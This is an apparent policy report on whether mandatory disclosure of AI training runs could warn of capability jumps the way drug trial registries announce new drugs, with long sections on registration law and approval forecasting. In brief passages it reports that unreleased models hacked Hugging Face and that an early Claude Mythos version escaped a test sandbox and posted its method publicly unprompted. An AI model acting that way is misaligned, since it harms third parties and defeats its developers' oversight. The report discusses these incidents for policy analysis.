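# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Training Runs as an Early Warning of Capability Jumps

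## What early warning means for drugs and for AI models

Mandatory disclosure of AI training runs means legally requiring developers to tell a government or the public about the large computations that produce their new models, before those models come into use. One reason to require this is to get early warning that AI is about to become much more capable. Medicine already has a similar practice called trial registration. Organisations that test drugs in people enter the trials in public databases, so outsiders can often follow a new drug for years before any doctor prescribes it. By contrast, outsiders usually learn what the most capable AI models, called frontier models, can do on the day of release or afterwards. The question is whether reports on training runs, together with tests at set stages of development, could give governments and the public notice similar to what trial registries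 give about drugs.

The question became more pressing in November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they have released. Her sources are more than two dozen unnamed people who know the internal debates, but part of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also describes an argument in and around the two companies over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use only. Outsiders now learn about models when they are released, so they will need another way to learn about the strongest ones if companies stop releasing them.

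The law offers limited help so far. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), governments and the public generally cannot see how developers use AI inside their own companies, and most legal duties begin only when a developer releases a system to others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also finds little outside oversight of the models that developers use to automate AI research, though it lists newer rules in California, New York and the European Union that call for private periodic reports.

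### Lead time, capability jumps and three kinds of warning

Lead time is the time between when outsiders learn something useful about a drug or model and when it can affect the world. For a drug, this period ends fairly clearly at regulatory approval, because hardly anyone outside a trial takes the drug before then. A model can have effects before public release, or without one, through internal use, which is the developer's use of the model inside the company.

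How much internal use matters is open to dispute. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex. Sottiaux called the model GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in the period before its general release, and wrote that higher productivity had let OpenAI bring some of its plans forward by six months. He has a product to promote, and his remark is an impression rather than a measurement. Harm to third parties is harder to dismiss. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. If a model can break into another firm's systems while its developer is still testing it, release is too late an end point for measuring lead time, and outsiders who first hear of a model after internal use has begun have a negative lead time.

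A capability jump is a gain in what the best AI models can do that is much larger or earlier than informed outsiders expected. Disclosure by itself changes only what people expect. A report that a company has started an unusually large training run doesn't make the resulting model any weaker, but it may let people anticipate a gain that would otherwise have been a jump, and give them some time to prepare.

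Developers can measure a gain in capability more easily than they can measure how surprising it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes one attempt to measure the gain. The company combined scores on hundreds of standardised tests, or benchmarks, into a single capability number for each model, and plotted its own best models over time. It then split the line at a chosen date and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the split. Anthropic cautions that the error bars for Mythos are large, because few existing benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a strong model precisely. The comparison is also only with Anthropic's own past models, and most of the benchmarks are internal. The result is decent evidence that the company's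 progress had sped up, but showing that informed outsiders had expected less would require their forecasts.

A warning can reveal that something is coming, when it will arrive, and what it will be able to do, but often it reveals only some of these. In March 2026 outsiders learned of Mythos by accident, when Anthropic left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the draft revealed the model's existence and that Anthropic considered it well ahead of all others in cybersecurity. The draft was much vaguer about timing, stating that Anthropic would begin with a small group of early-access users and that the model was not yet ready for general release.

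Different people also need different parts of the warning. Someone who plans a hospital's drug budget mostly needs dates, but someone who maintains a bank's software needs to know whether the next model can find its vulnerabilities, and can do little with a date alone. News that a developer has begun a large training run would, by itself, show that a new model is coming and support a rough guess at when. What the model will be able to do is the hardest part to learn in advance and, for most purposes, the most valuable.

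### A drug from laboratory to approval

A company with a new compound for high blood pressure first tests it in the laboratory and in animals to answer basic questions about safety, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *The Drug Development Process*. These preclinical studies are usually not very large, according to an overview by University of Florida Biotility, but they must provide detailed information on dosing and toxicity. The researchers then review the findings and decide whether to test the compound in people.

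Preclinical work, such as animal testing, is no substitute for studying how a drug interacts with the human body, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research (trials in people). The company must therefore go through the Investigational New Drug process before it can start these trials.

Those trials proceed in phases, which are stages of drug testing in people. *Phases of Clinical Trials*, a glossary entry from NCATS, a US government research centre, defines the phases by a trial's objective, number of participants and other characteristics. Phase 1 trials are small and mostly concern safety. In phase 2, the company looks for early signs that the compound lowers blood pressure. Phase 3 trials are large and are meant to confirm the effect. The official list also includes an exploratory early phase 1 and a phase 4, which follows approval.

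For each trial, the company must commit in advance to a primary outcome, the one result that will count as the test of success. For the blood-pressure drug, this might be the average fall in pressure after twelve weeks, compared with patients on a placebo. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, has a slightly looser definition, reproduced by the Lupus Research Alliance, of the primary outcome as the planned measure that is most important for evaluating the treatment's effect. Most studies have one such measure, and some have several. NCATS's *Study outcome measurement* explains that, to avoid bias, investigators must choose their measures before the study begins. They may add secondary measures, but a good secondary result cannot replace the primary one when the company applies for approval, so if the drug fails to lower blood pressure, the company cannot claim the trial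 as a success because patients slept better.

If the trials go well, the company submits its data to the FDA, whose review teams examine all of it and decide whether to approve the drug. Safety monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy organisation, estimates that it takes an average of 8.5 years to get from early laboratory discovery to approval. A drug may become visible to outsiders only partway through that period, because laboratory work can stay private and the definition of a covered drug trial in US law, as reproduced by UTMB, a medical university in Texas, excludes phase 1.

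### An AI model from plan to release

A training run is the computation that produces a model, including initial training on large data sets and later reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. In planning a run, a developer decides what data to use, how to build the model and how much computation to use. The size of a run is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a hundred days would carry out about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer can calculate this total before the run starts from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, but no comparable calculation gives the abilities of the finished model.

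Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic described its development in some detail. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, used public web pages, public and private data sets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic then did substantial post-training to turn the raw model into an assistant that behaves in line with a set of values the company has published. At frontier companies, post-training typically includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for passing tests. Mills names reinforcement learning as one of the techniques behind the recent rapid gains, so a report that covered only pretraining could miss much of what makes a model strong.

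During training, Anthropic saved and tested snapshots, which are copies of the model at a given point. Early results suggested that the model was very capable. With earlier models, the company had allowed internal use as soon as tests during training showed that a snapshot was ready. This time it was worried enough to wait 24 hours before making the first usable version available in internal tools where the model could act on its own. During that time, a team of alignment, interpretability and security specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments, mainly to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

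The review did not catch everything. In one later test, Anthropic told an early version to break out of a closed test computer. It reached the open internet and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first used them. Insiders can also be late to learn what a model does, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that staff with access to an internal system may not know all of its capabilities, including the dangerous ones. A disclosure rule cannot make a developer report what nobody at the company has found out yet.

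Fortune published its story about the leaked draft on 26 March, thirty days after internal use began. On 7 April Anthropic published the system card and offered the model to a limited set of partners for cybersecurity work only. It had also given the model to outside testers, including government organisations, so some outsiders, such as officials, may know about a model while the public does not. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model from the same class, for general use. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes the safeguards that the company credited for its change of mind. They block answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity and pass most such requests to a weaker model.

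OpenAI handled Astra differently, speaking publicly about the model before releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. On 18 August, before Astra's external deployment, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. A model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this finding on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date as the release. Astra shows that a developer can give notice of a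 model's capabilities before the public gets access, though in this case OpenAI chose whether and when to do so.

### What exists when the testing starts

Both sequences run from private work through tests to a decision about wider use, but they differ in what exists when testing starts. The blood-pressure compound is finished before the first volunteer takes it. The company may change the dose or the form of the tablet, but the molecule stays the same from phase 1 through phase 3. A drug trial therefore uncovers a property the compound already has, and much of the time is spent recruiting patients and waiting to see what happens to them.

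A drug entering a phase 3 trial is a substance that chemists can already analyse, but an AI model has yet to be made when its training run begins. A report filed at that point can describe only the developer's plan, the data set and the computing budget. The model acquires its abilities during the run, so test results from a snapshot halfway through describe something that will soon change. With Mythos, training also overlapped with use. Staff were already using early versions when Anthropic found the reckless behaviour, and the company then adjusted the training at several points to reduce it. Almost all of the incidents it recorded, and all of the severe ones, involved versions that differ from the final model.

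The rest of this report first covers how drug trial registration works, how well people have used it to forecast new drugs, and where it has failed through missing results, altered outcomes and surprises. It then covers the reports that AI developers must already make, how well the size of a training run predicts what a model can do, and what tests at set stages can add. Together, these help estimate how much lead time disclosure could give and identify what a rule designed for early warning would need.

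## How trial registration works

Trial registration in the United States began as a way to help patients find trials to join. A 1997 law required the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to build a public list of trials of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. Companies had to submit a trial's details within 21 days of the approval of its protocol, or written plan (Sheehan, 2008, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting*). The list went online as ClinicalTrials.gov on 29 February 2000. At first it mainly included NIH-funded studies, according to *History, Policies, and Laws*, the registry's own timeline.

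### The journal editors' rule

Medical journal editors wanted a more complete list, and for a different reason. A company could run several trials of a drug and publish only the favorable ones, leading doctors to overrate the drug. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its eleven member journals would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had entered it in a public registry by the time they began enrolling patients. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register. The registry had to be free to read, open to anyone registering a trial and run by a non-profit organization. The editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov.

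Registrations rose sharply. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese registry, counted 112 academic trials registered in September 2005, the month of the deadline. The monthly figure then stayed below 40 until May 2008, so much of the peak was probably a backlog of older trials. *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 36,249 trials from about 140 countries by May 2007.

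The rule most likely worked because it gave researchers a reason to comply while they still could. Academics need publications for their careers, and companies need respected journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs. A team that enrolled patients before registering could not fix the mistake later, so anyone who might want to publish in *The Lancet* had to register at the outset, before knowing whether the results would be good. The rule was also easy to enforce, because an editor only had to ask for a registration number when the manuscript arrived. The 1997 law was much weaker. It covered only drugs for serious illnesses, and Congress didn't add fines until 2007.

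The rule had less effect on anyone who didn't care about publishing in those journals. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which pooled 19 studies, estimated that the registered share of published randomised trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

The editors expected companies to object that registration would reveal their research plans to competitors and erode their competitive edge. They replied that greater public confidence in research would make up for this loss. They thus conceded that companies would lose some advantage, but did not estimate how much.

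### What a company must file, and when

Congress expanded the requirements in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which covered more kinds of trial, required summary results for some of them and set penalties. According to *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, a detailed rule took effect on 18 January 2017, and companies had to comply from 18 April 2017. eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the rule's current text.

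Each trial has one "responsible party" that must register it. This is normally the sponsor, the company that holds the FDA's permission to test the drug in people, but the sponsor can pass the duty to a lead investigator who controls the data. The rule covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs in phase 2 or later if they have a site in the United States, use a drug made there for export, or run under an FDA investigational application. A company that tests a foreign-made drug entirely abroad, without such an application, does not have to submit anything to ClinicalTrials.gov.

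Suppose the company with the blood-pressure drug enrols the first patient in its phase 3 trial on 1 March 2027. It must register within 21 days, by 22 March, and NIH then has 30 days to publish the entry. The public might hear of the trial as late as 21 April, 51 days after it started. The journals' deadline is earlier, so a company that hopes to publish its results will register before the first patient enrols.

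The form has about forty fields. Many of them, such as the eligibility criteria and the location of each site, still serve patients. A forecaster learns more from the disease, the phase, the planned number of participants, the start date and the expected primary completion date. That last date is when the company expects to examine the final participant for the primary outcome, so it is the best public clue to when the trial will have a result. The company must also give a name, a metric and a time point for the primary outcome, so it would have to write "mean change in systolic pressure from the start of treatment, at twelve weeks" rather than just "blood pressure".

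The company must then keep the entry up to date. It has 30 days to report a change in recruitment status, such as a halt, or to report that the trial has reached primary completion. If it suspends or ends the trial early, it must briefly explain why. It can report a change in the expected completion date in its general update, which is required at least once every twelve months. If a trial slipped by a year, the public entry could therefore still show the old date for most of that time. Each entry has a verification date, which shows how old the information might be.

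### Results, checks and penalties

Results are normally due one year after primary completion. If the company takes the last blood-pressure reading for the primary outcome on 30 June 2029, it has until 30 June 2030 to submit them, and NIH again has 30 days to publish. The company must report how many people started and finished the trial, the data for every primary and secondary outcome, the harms and deaths in each group, and the protocol with its amendments. It may black out trade secrets in the protocol.

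NIH staff can check submissions for apparent errors, gaps and inconsistencies. A company notified of a problem has 15 days to fix registration details and 25 days to fix results. Passing this check gives the company no legal defence if the information later proves false.

The FDA is responsible for punishing violations. It first sends a preliminary notice inviting the company to correct the problem, and may follow it with a formal notice of noncompliance, a fine or both, according to its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement. Under the 2007 Act, the fine can be as much as $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. For missing results, the FDA can add up to $10,000 for each day that the failure continues beyond 30 days after the formal notice, according to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a guide by the law firm McDermott. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, puts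 the current daily maximum at $15,107. Universities may be more afraid of losing grants, because federal health agencies must withhold grant money from a grantee that has not filed. The FDA seldom goes beyond the preliminary notice, and issued only eight formal notices between 2021 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.

### The WHO data set and the EU register

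Other countries have their own registries, and the World Health Organization (WHO) tries to keep them compatible. In 2006 it called for the registration of all clinical trials and listed 20 items that every entry should contain. Since 2007 it has run a search portal that collects entries from registries around the world, but nobody can register a trial there (PAHO, 2024).

WHO's data set overlaps heavily with the American form. Its example of a primary outcome is depression, measured by the Beck Depression Score 18 weeks after treatment ends. The list grew to 24 items in November 2017, with the addition of ethics review, completion date, summary results and a data-sharing statement, according to WHO's *The Trial Registration Data Set (TRDS) has been expanded* (2017). For its first eleven years, the international minimum did not include the date a trial would finish. A data set designed for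 forecasting would probably have included it, but the designers were trying to stop people from hiding trials.

The European Union has gone furthest in tying registration to permission. Its Clinical Trials Information System, which opened in 2022, is both a public register and the place where companies apply to run a trial. It has received nearly 13,000 initial applications, and member states have authorised more than 10,600 trials, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Because companies must apply through the register, they can't lawfully start a trial before registering it, which largely removes the American problem of the missing 51 days.

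The EU also requires scientific results and a summary for lay readers, normally within a year of the end of the trial, according to TranspariMED, a campaign group. That period can start later than the American one, because a trial often continues after the last measurement of its primary outcome. National regulators in 30 countries enforce these requirements. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* reported that sanctions were likely to be slow, complex and little used.

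### What the rules leave hidden

Like US law, the editors' 2004 policy left out phase 1 trials. The editors cared about trials that might change how doctors treat patients, which a small study of how the body absorbs a compound rarely does. WHO's *International Clinical Trials Registry Platform (ICTRP)* counts phases 1 to 4 as clinical trials, but WHO can't fine a company that ignores it. Some companies register phase 1 trials voluntarily.

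The exemption deprives forecasters of the earliest public sign that a new kind of drug is being tested in people. It also makes the share of drugs that survive phase 1 hard to estimate, because unregistered drugs that fail may leave no public record. Forecasters learn about a successful drug when its phase 2 trial starts, which delays their notice by the length of phase 1 plus any gap before phase 2.

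The second gap, which is probably more damaging, concerns results. Before the 2017 rule, companies did not have to post results for drugs that the FDA had never approved. Now they must, but a company can delay by certifying, before the ordinary deadline, that it intends to continue developing the drug and is seeking approval or may seek it later. Almost any company still developing a drug could certify this. Results then become due 30 days after the FDA approves the drug, or once the company has withdrawn its application and not resubmitted it for 210 days, and no later than two years after the certificate. In the example, the blood-pressure results could stay off the registry until the summer of 2032, three years after the company had the data, and NIH can grant extensions beyond that.

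If the FDA approves the drug in the meantime, the official results can appear after doctors have begun to prescribe it. The registry gives years of lead time on the drug's existence and a fair idea of timing, but its lead time on whether the drug works may be negative. Outsiders have to guess from later entries. A new phase 3 entry suggests that phase 2 went well, while the lack of one might mean failure, a shortage of money or a slow committee.

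When the FDA sends a letter refusing to approve a new use for a drug already on sale, the company has 30 days to report its trial results. The eCFR lists no such deadline after a refusal for a drug that has never been approved, so the company can withhold the results until the two years run out.

Trials of unapproved medical devices get more confidentiality. The company must register the trial with NIH, but NIH keeps the entry private until the FDA approves or clears the device, unless the company agrees to earlier publication. This informs officials but not the public, much like the private reports that some AI developers must now file. Journals still have some leverage, because ICMJE journals won't consider publishing a device trial that isn't publicly registered.

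Companies can also ask for a waiver from reporting results in extraordinary circumstances, on grounds of public health or national security. NIH notes the waiver in the public entry, and the health secretary must explain it to Congress within 30 days.

### How the change history exposes a moved goalpost

Registration also puts the primary outcome on the public record. This matters because researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the data can make many failed trials look successful. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one measure. If a trial records twenty independent measures, the chance that at least one looks beneficial is 1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or about 40%.

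ClinicalTrials.gov makes this visible by keeping every earlier version of an entry, so a company that changes its primary outcome can't erase the old one. If the blood-pressure company replaces "change at twelve weeks" with "share of patients who reach a target pressure at twenty-four weeks", anyone can read both versions and see when the entry changed. They can then compare that date with the primary completion date. A change during the first month, when there was little data to see, may have an innocent cause, such as advice from a regulator, but a change after the last reading looks much worse. Readers can also compare the original entry with the published article, in case the company switched outcomes there without updating the registry.

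The method can't reveal a decision that the company made before registering, because the history starts with the first entry. The date of an update can also lag behind the decision. If the company has to tell participants about a change to the protocol, it must update the entry within 30 days of the ethics board's approval, but otherwise it may have up to a year. The dated protocol that comes with the results helps establish when the company made the decision, but it arrives late. The registry only stores the versions, so somebody else has to read them.

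### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

If researchers used to pick favourable outcomes and registration stopped them, successful trials should have become rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this decline among trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH. They included every randomised trial of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease in adults that the institute supported between 1970 and 2012 and that had direct costs above $500,000 a year. They chose large trials because nearly all of these are published, so missing papers were unlikely to distort the count. They and the institute searched the grant databases separately, and 55 trials qualified.

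Kaplan and Irvin used the same method to recalculate the effect on each primary outcome and sorted the trials into significant benefit, significant harm and null, meaning no clear effect either way. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit (57%). Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, 2 did (8%). One trial in each group found harm. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

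Twelve of the 25 later trials reported significant benefits on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their investigators had been free to present one of those measures as the primary outcome, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. Consistent with this, seven of the 30 earlier papers never specified a primary outcome, while all of the later ones did.

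Kaplan and Irvin tested several other explanations for the decline. Tougher comparisons in later trials don't seem to explain it, because the share that used a placebo hardly changed, at 60% before 2000 and 64% after. A loss of industry support doesn't fit either, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some. Improvements in ordinary heart care were harder to dismiss, because a new treatment has less to add when patients already do well. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused the decline.

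Their tables give further reasons for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov launched. Those teams registered partway through, so the registry can't have shaped their original plans, though it may have discouraged late changes. The two groups of trials also measured different things. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, which a drug can shift more easily than it can prevent deaths or heart attacks. Only four of the 25 later trials had a primary outcome of that kind, and they accounted for one of the two successes. Very large trials seldom succeed anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120.

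The drop from 57% to 8% is large, and the twelve trials with good secondary results make it plausible that fixing outcomes in advance accounts for some of it. We can't tell how much from this sample, because all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were. Separating the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000 would require registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

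## How registered trials became forecasts of new drugs

Most drugs that enter trials are never approved, so forecasting new drugs from a list of registered trials also requires knowing what share of drugs at each stage have gone on to the next. This share is called the transition probability.

### From a list of trials to a number

Take a drug that has just entered phase 2. The company must still move it into phase 3, apply to the FDA for approval, and get it. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, quote transition probabilities for these steps from an industry study of 2011–2020, which the biotech trade association BIO co-published. They are about 0.29, 0.58 and 0.91. The drug's chance of approval, p, is their product:

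p = 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.153

The figures can be multiplied because each is a share of the drugs that reached that stage. The 0.58, for example, applies only to drugs that have entered phase 3.

Now suppose the registry lists 100 drugs like this one. The expected number of approvals is the sum of their individual chances. If the drugs succeed or fail independently of each other, the variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over all of them. With N drugs that share the same p, this gives:

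expected approvals = Np = 100 × 0.153 ≈ 15

standard deviation = √(Np(1 − p)) = √(100 × 0.153 × 0.847) ≈ 3.6

If each of 100 drugs independently had a 15% chance of becoming a new medicine, the number that succeeded would fall between 8 and 22 about 95% of the time. That range is precise enough to help a health insurer plan, but it is little use to someone who cares about one particular drug. A forecaster who predicted failure for every drug would be right about 85 times out of 100 but would miss every new medicine.

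Forecasters can also estimate the consequences of approvals. *The estimated annual financial impact of gene therapy in the United States* starts with a list of gene therapies in late-stage trials and simulates whether each disease gets an approved therapy. For each disease that does, it estimates the approval year, the number of patients and the price, then adds up the spending.

Approval dates are easier to forecast than success, but the forecasts are still rough. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) found that the median trial lasted 2.9 years in phase 2 and 3.8 years in phase 3. Someone who sees a phase 2 trial begin can therefore expect a successful drug to need very roughly seven more years of trials, plus the FDA's review. The fifteen approvals in the example would be spread over several years. The review can also take longer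 than planned. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) found that the FDA approved only 57% of applications at the first attempt, and that drugs approved after a first refusal took 15 months longer on average. More recently, IQVIA, a health data company, found that the gaps between one trial and the next had grown by three months.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. *The clinical trials puzzle* counted 339 new drugs that entered trials between 2011 and 2020, and only 88 aimed at a protein that no earlier drug had targeted. If ten companies test drugs against the same protein and the theory behind that target is wrong, all ten will probably fail. If the outcomes of every pair of drugs have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of approvals grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. Even a correlation of 0.05 would raise the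 standard deviation in the example from 3.6 to 8.8. The forecaster would still expect 15 approvals, but 5 or 25 would no longer be surprising.

The number of approvals is also a poor guide to how much the new drugs will matter. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011, and only 49% ever appeared in a top-3,000 ranking, a modest test of market success. A forecaster could predict the number of approvals exactly and still miss that one of the drugs would transform the treatment of a disease.

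### Why published success rates differ

The calculation depends on the transition probabilities, and published estimates of these vary widely. The common rule of thumb that one drug in ten succeeds comes from Hay and colleagues, who used BioMedTracker, a commercial database, to follow 4,451 drugs from 835 companies between 2003 and 2011. For each phase, they divided the number of development programmes that advanced by the number that either advanced or stopped, excluding those still under way. Multiplying these rates gave them a 10.4% chance of approval from phase 1. Hay and colleagues disclosed that two of the five authors worked for the database's owner and one for BIO.

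Later studies with the same database found lower rates. The BIO study of 2011–2020 put the chance of approval at 7.9%. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, put it at 6.7% for 2014–2023, using 10,954 programmes. He works for Citeline, which now sells the database. He reports that success in phase 1 fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, and attributes this partly to companies looking for signs of benefit earlier and dropping weak drugs sooner. But if companies were only dropping the same drugs sooner, success in phases 2 and 3 should have risen, and it fell too. Chancellor also points to the growing share of cancer drugs, which have a 4.7% chance of approval, and to companies having already developed the easier drugs.

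BioPharma Dive reported estimates by McKinsey researchers that success rates fell from 16.4% for 1996–1999 to 7.5% for 2008–2011, then rose to 11.6% for 2012–2014. A forecaster who used the 1996–1999 rate for drugs entering trials a decade later would have predicted about twice as many approvals as there were.

Estimates of the approval rate depend at least as much on how researchers handle missing trials as on the period they study. Wong and colleagues used a much larger commercial data set, with 406,038 entries on 21,143 compounds from 2000 to 2015, and found that 13.8% of industry programmes reached approval. When they applied the older method to the same data, they got 6.9%.

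For example, suppose that ten drugs enter phase 2 and four go on to phase 3, but the database has no phase 2 record for two of those four. The older method would count eight drugs in phase 2 and two that advanced, a rate of 25%. Wong and colleagues reason that a drug in phase 3 must normally have passed phase 2, so they add the two missing records and get the correct rate of 40%. They call this the path-by-path approach because it follows each drug through all its phases instead of treating each phase separately.

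This correction can also overestimate the success rate. A missing trial can be inferred if the drug later appears in phase 3, but not if the drug fails and disappears from the records, so filling in the gaps adds successes but never failures. The method also counts a phase 2 success for a drug that skipped the phase, as the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab did. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes fairly complete records. That assumption is weakest for phase 1 trials because of the US exemption, so the true rate for their period may well lie between 6.9% and 13.8%.

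Their path-by-path transition probabilities are 66.4%, 58.3% and 59.0%, which multiply to 22.8%, but their overall success rate is 13.8%. The overall rate and the phase rates treat unfinished programmes differently, so a forecaster who applies the simple formula to the paper's three phase rates won't get its headline result.

Success rates also depend on whether researchers count drugs or each use of a drug. Hay and colleagues give the example of an antibody that is tested against four cancers and approved for one. The success rate is 25% if each use counts separately and 100% if the drug counts once. Their estimate rises from 10.4% to 15.3% when they count only each drug's most advanced use. Some of this increase is an artefact, because when the most advanced use fails, the database moves that label to another use still in development.

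Schuhmacher and colleagues counted each drug once and did not use transition probabilities. They compared the 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies had in trials between 2006 and 2022 with the companies' 274 approvals. The average success rate per company was 14.3%. This method avoids missing phases, but some drugs in the count were still in trials when the period ended, and some approvals at the start probably came from earlier work.

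| Source | Years | What counts as one success | Approval from phase 1 | Approval from phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | One drug for one disease | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | One drug, most advanced use | 15.3% | 23.1% |
| BIO study | 2011–2020 | One drug for one disease | 7.9% | 15.1% |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | One drug for one disease | 6.7% | 14.1% |
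| Wong and colleagues, path-by-path | 2000–2015 | One drug for one disease | 13.8% | 35.1% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | One drug, first approval | 14.3% | not estimated |

For the 100 phase 2 drugs in the example, these rates give between 14 and 35 approvals. The gap of 21 is almost six times the standard deviation of 3.6, so choosing the wrong rate can cause a much larger error than chance. The forecaster has to count drugs the same way as the study that supplied the rate. For example, a list with one entry per drug needs a rate per drug.

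### Predicting a single trial

A forecaster can do better than the general average by using the record of similar drugs. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer programmes entering phase 1 reached approval, against 33.4% of programmes for vaccines against infectious diseases, so most vaccine programmes still failed. Using the older method, they also found a 10.3% success rate for programmes that selected patients by a biomarker, a measurable biological sign such as a mutation, and 5.5% for the rest.

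The company developing a drug is a less reliable guide to its chances. Schuhmacher and colleagues found success rates from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. But the study counted only first approvals, and AbbVie put much of its effort into getting new uses approved for Humira, an arthritis drug already on sale. Its low rate may therefore reflect its strategy more than the odds for its next new drug.

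A company's decision to start a phase 3 trial is a form of expert forecast. The company has seen all its phase 2 data, including results that outsiders may not see for years, and is about to spend a great deal of money, so it presumably thinks the trial has a decent chance of success. Yet in the BIO study, 42% of drugs that finished with phase 3 never reached an application for approval. The companies weren't necessarily overconfident, since some may knowingly run trials that are likely to fail because a successful drug would be so profitable. But the failures show that even people with the best information and strong financial reasons to forecast accurately can't remove most of the uncertainty.

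Statistical models might find patterns that these experts miss. *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal contest that Novartis, a large drug company, held to build such models. More than 50 teams from 25 of its offices took part, starting from research at MIT and a commercial data set. Five years later, *DeepImagine* (2026) called predicting the outcome of an upcoming trial "notoriously difficult" and cited recent evidence that AI models do it poorly.

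Comparing two trials is difficult because they usually differ in several ways at once, such as the drug, the number of patients and the outcome measured. *DeepImagine* tries to get around this by starting from an old trial with a known result and changing one feature at a time until it matches the new trial. At each step, a language model estimates how the result would change. Models trained this way did substantially better than models trained to predict the outcome directly, but the direct approach is weak, so their predictions could still contain a lot of error.

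High scores for these models can be misleading. A language model may have been trained on text that reports an old trial's result, so a correct answer could come from memory rather than prediction. *CT Open* (2026) addresses this with a live platform meant to keep known results out of the test. A model can also score well just because most trials fail. According to Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials 2025* (2026), 36% of industry trials that finished in 2025 succeeded, up from 33% the year before. A program that predicted failure every time would have scored 64% for 2025. A better test is whether about 30% of the trials given a 30% chance of success go on to succeed, and whether the trials that succeed tend to get higher chances than those that fail.

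### What registration added

Researchers estimated drugs' success rates long before there were public trial registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which went online in 2000. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 estimates of how often drugs failed in trials between 1963 and 2017. The earliest covers 211 compounds tested in 1963–1965, of which 90.5% failed. Up to the early 1980s, researchers mostly got their data by surveying drug companies, and from the 1990s they increasingly used databases. The early samples often had fewer than 100 drugs, but the average failure rate in each decade stayed between about 80% and 91%.

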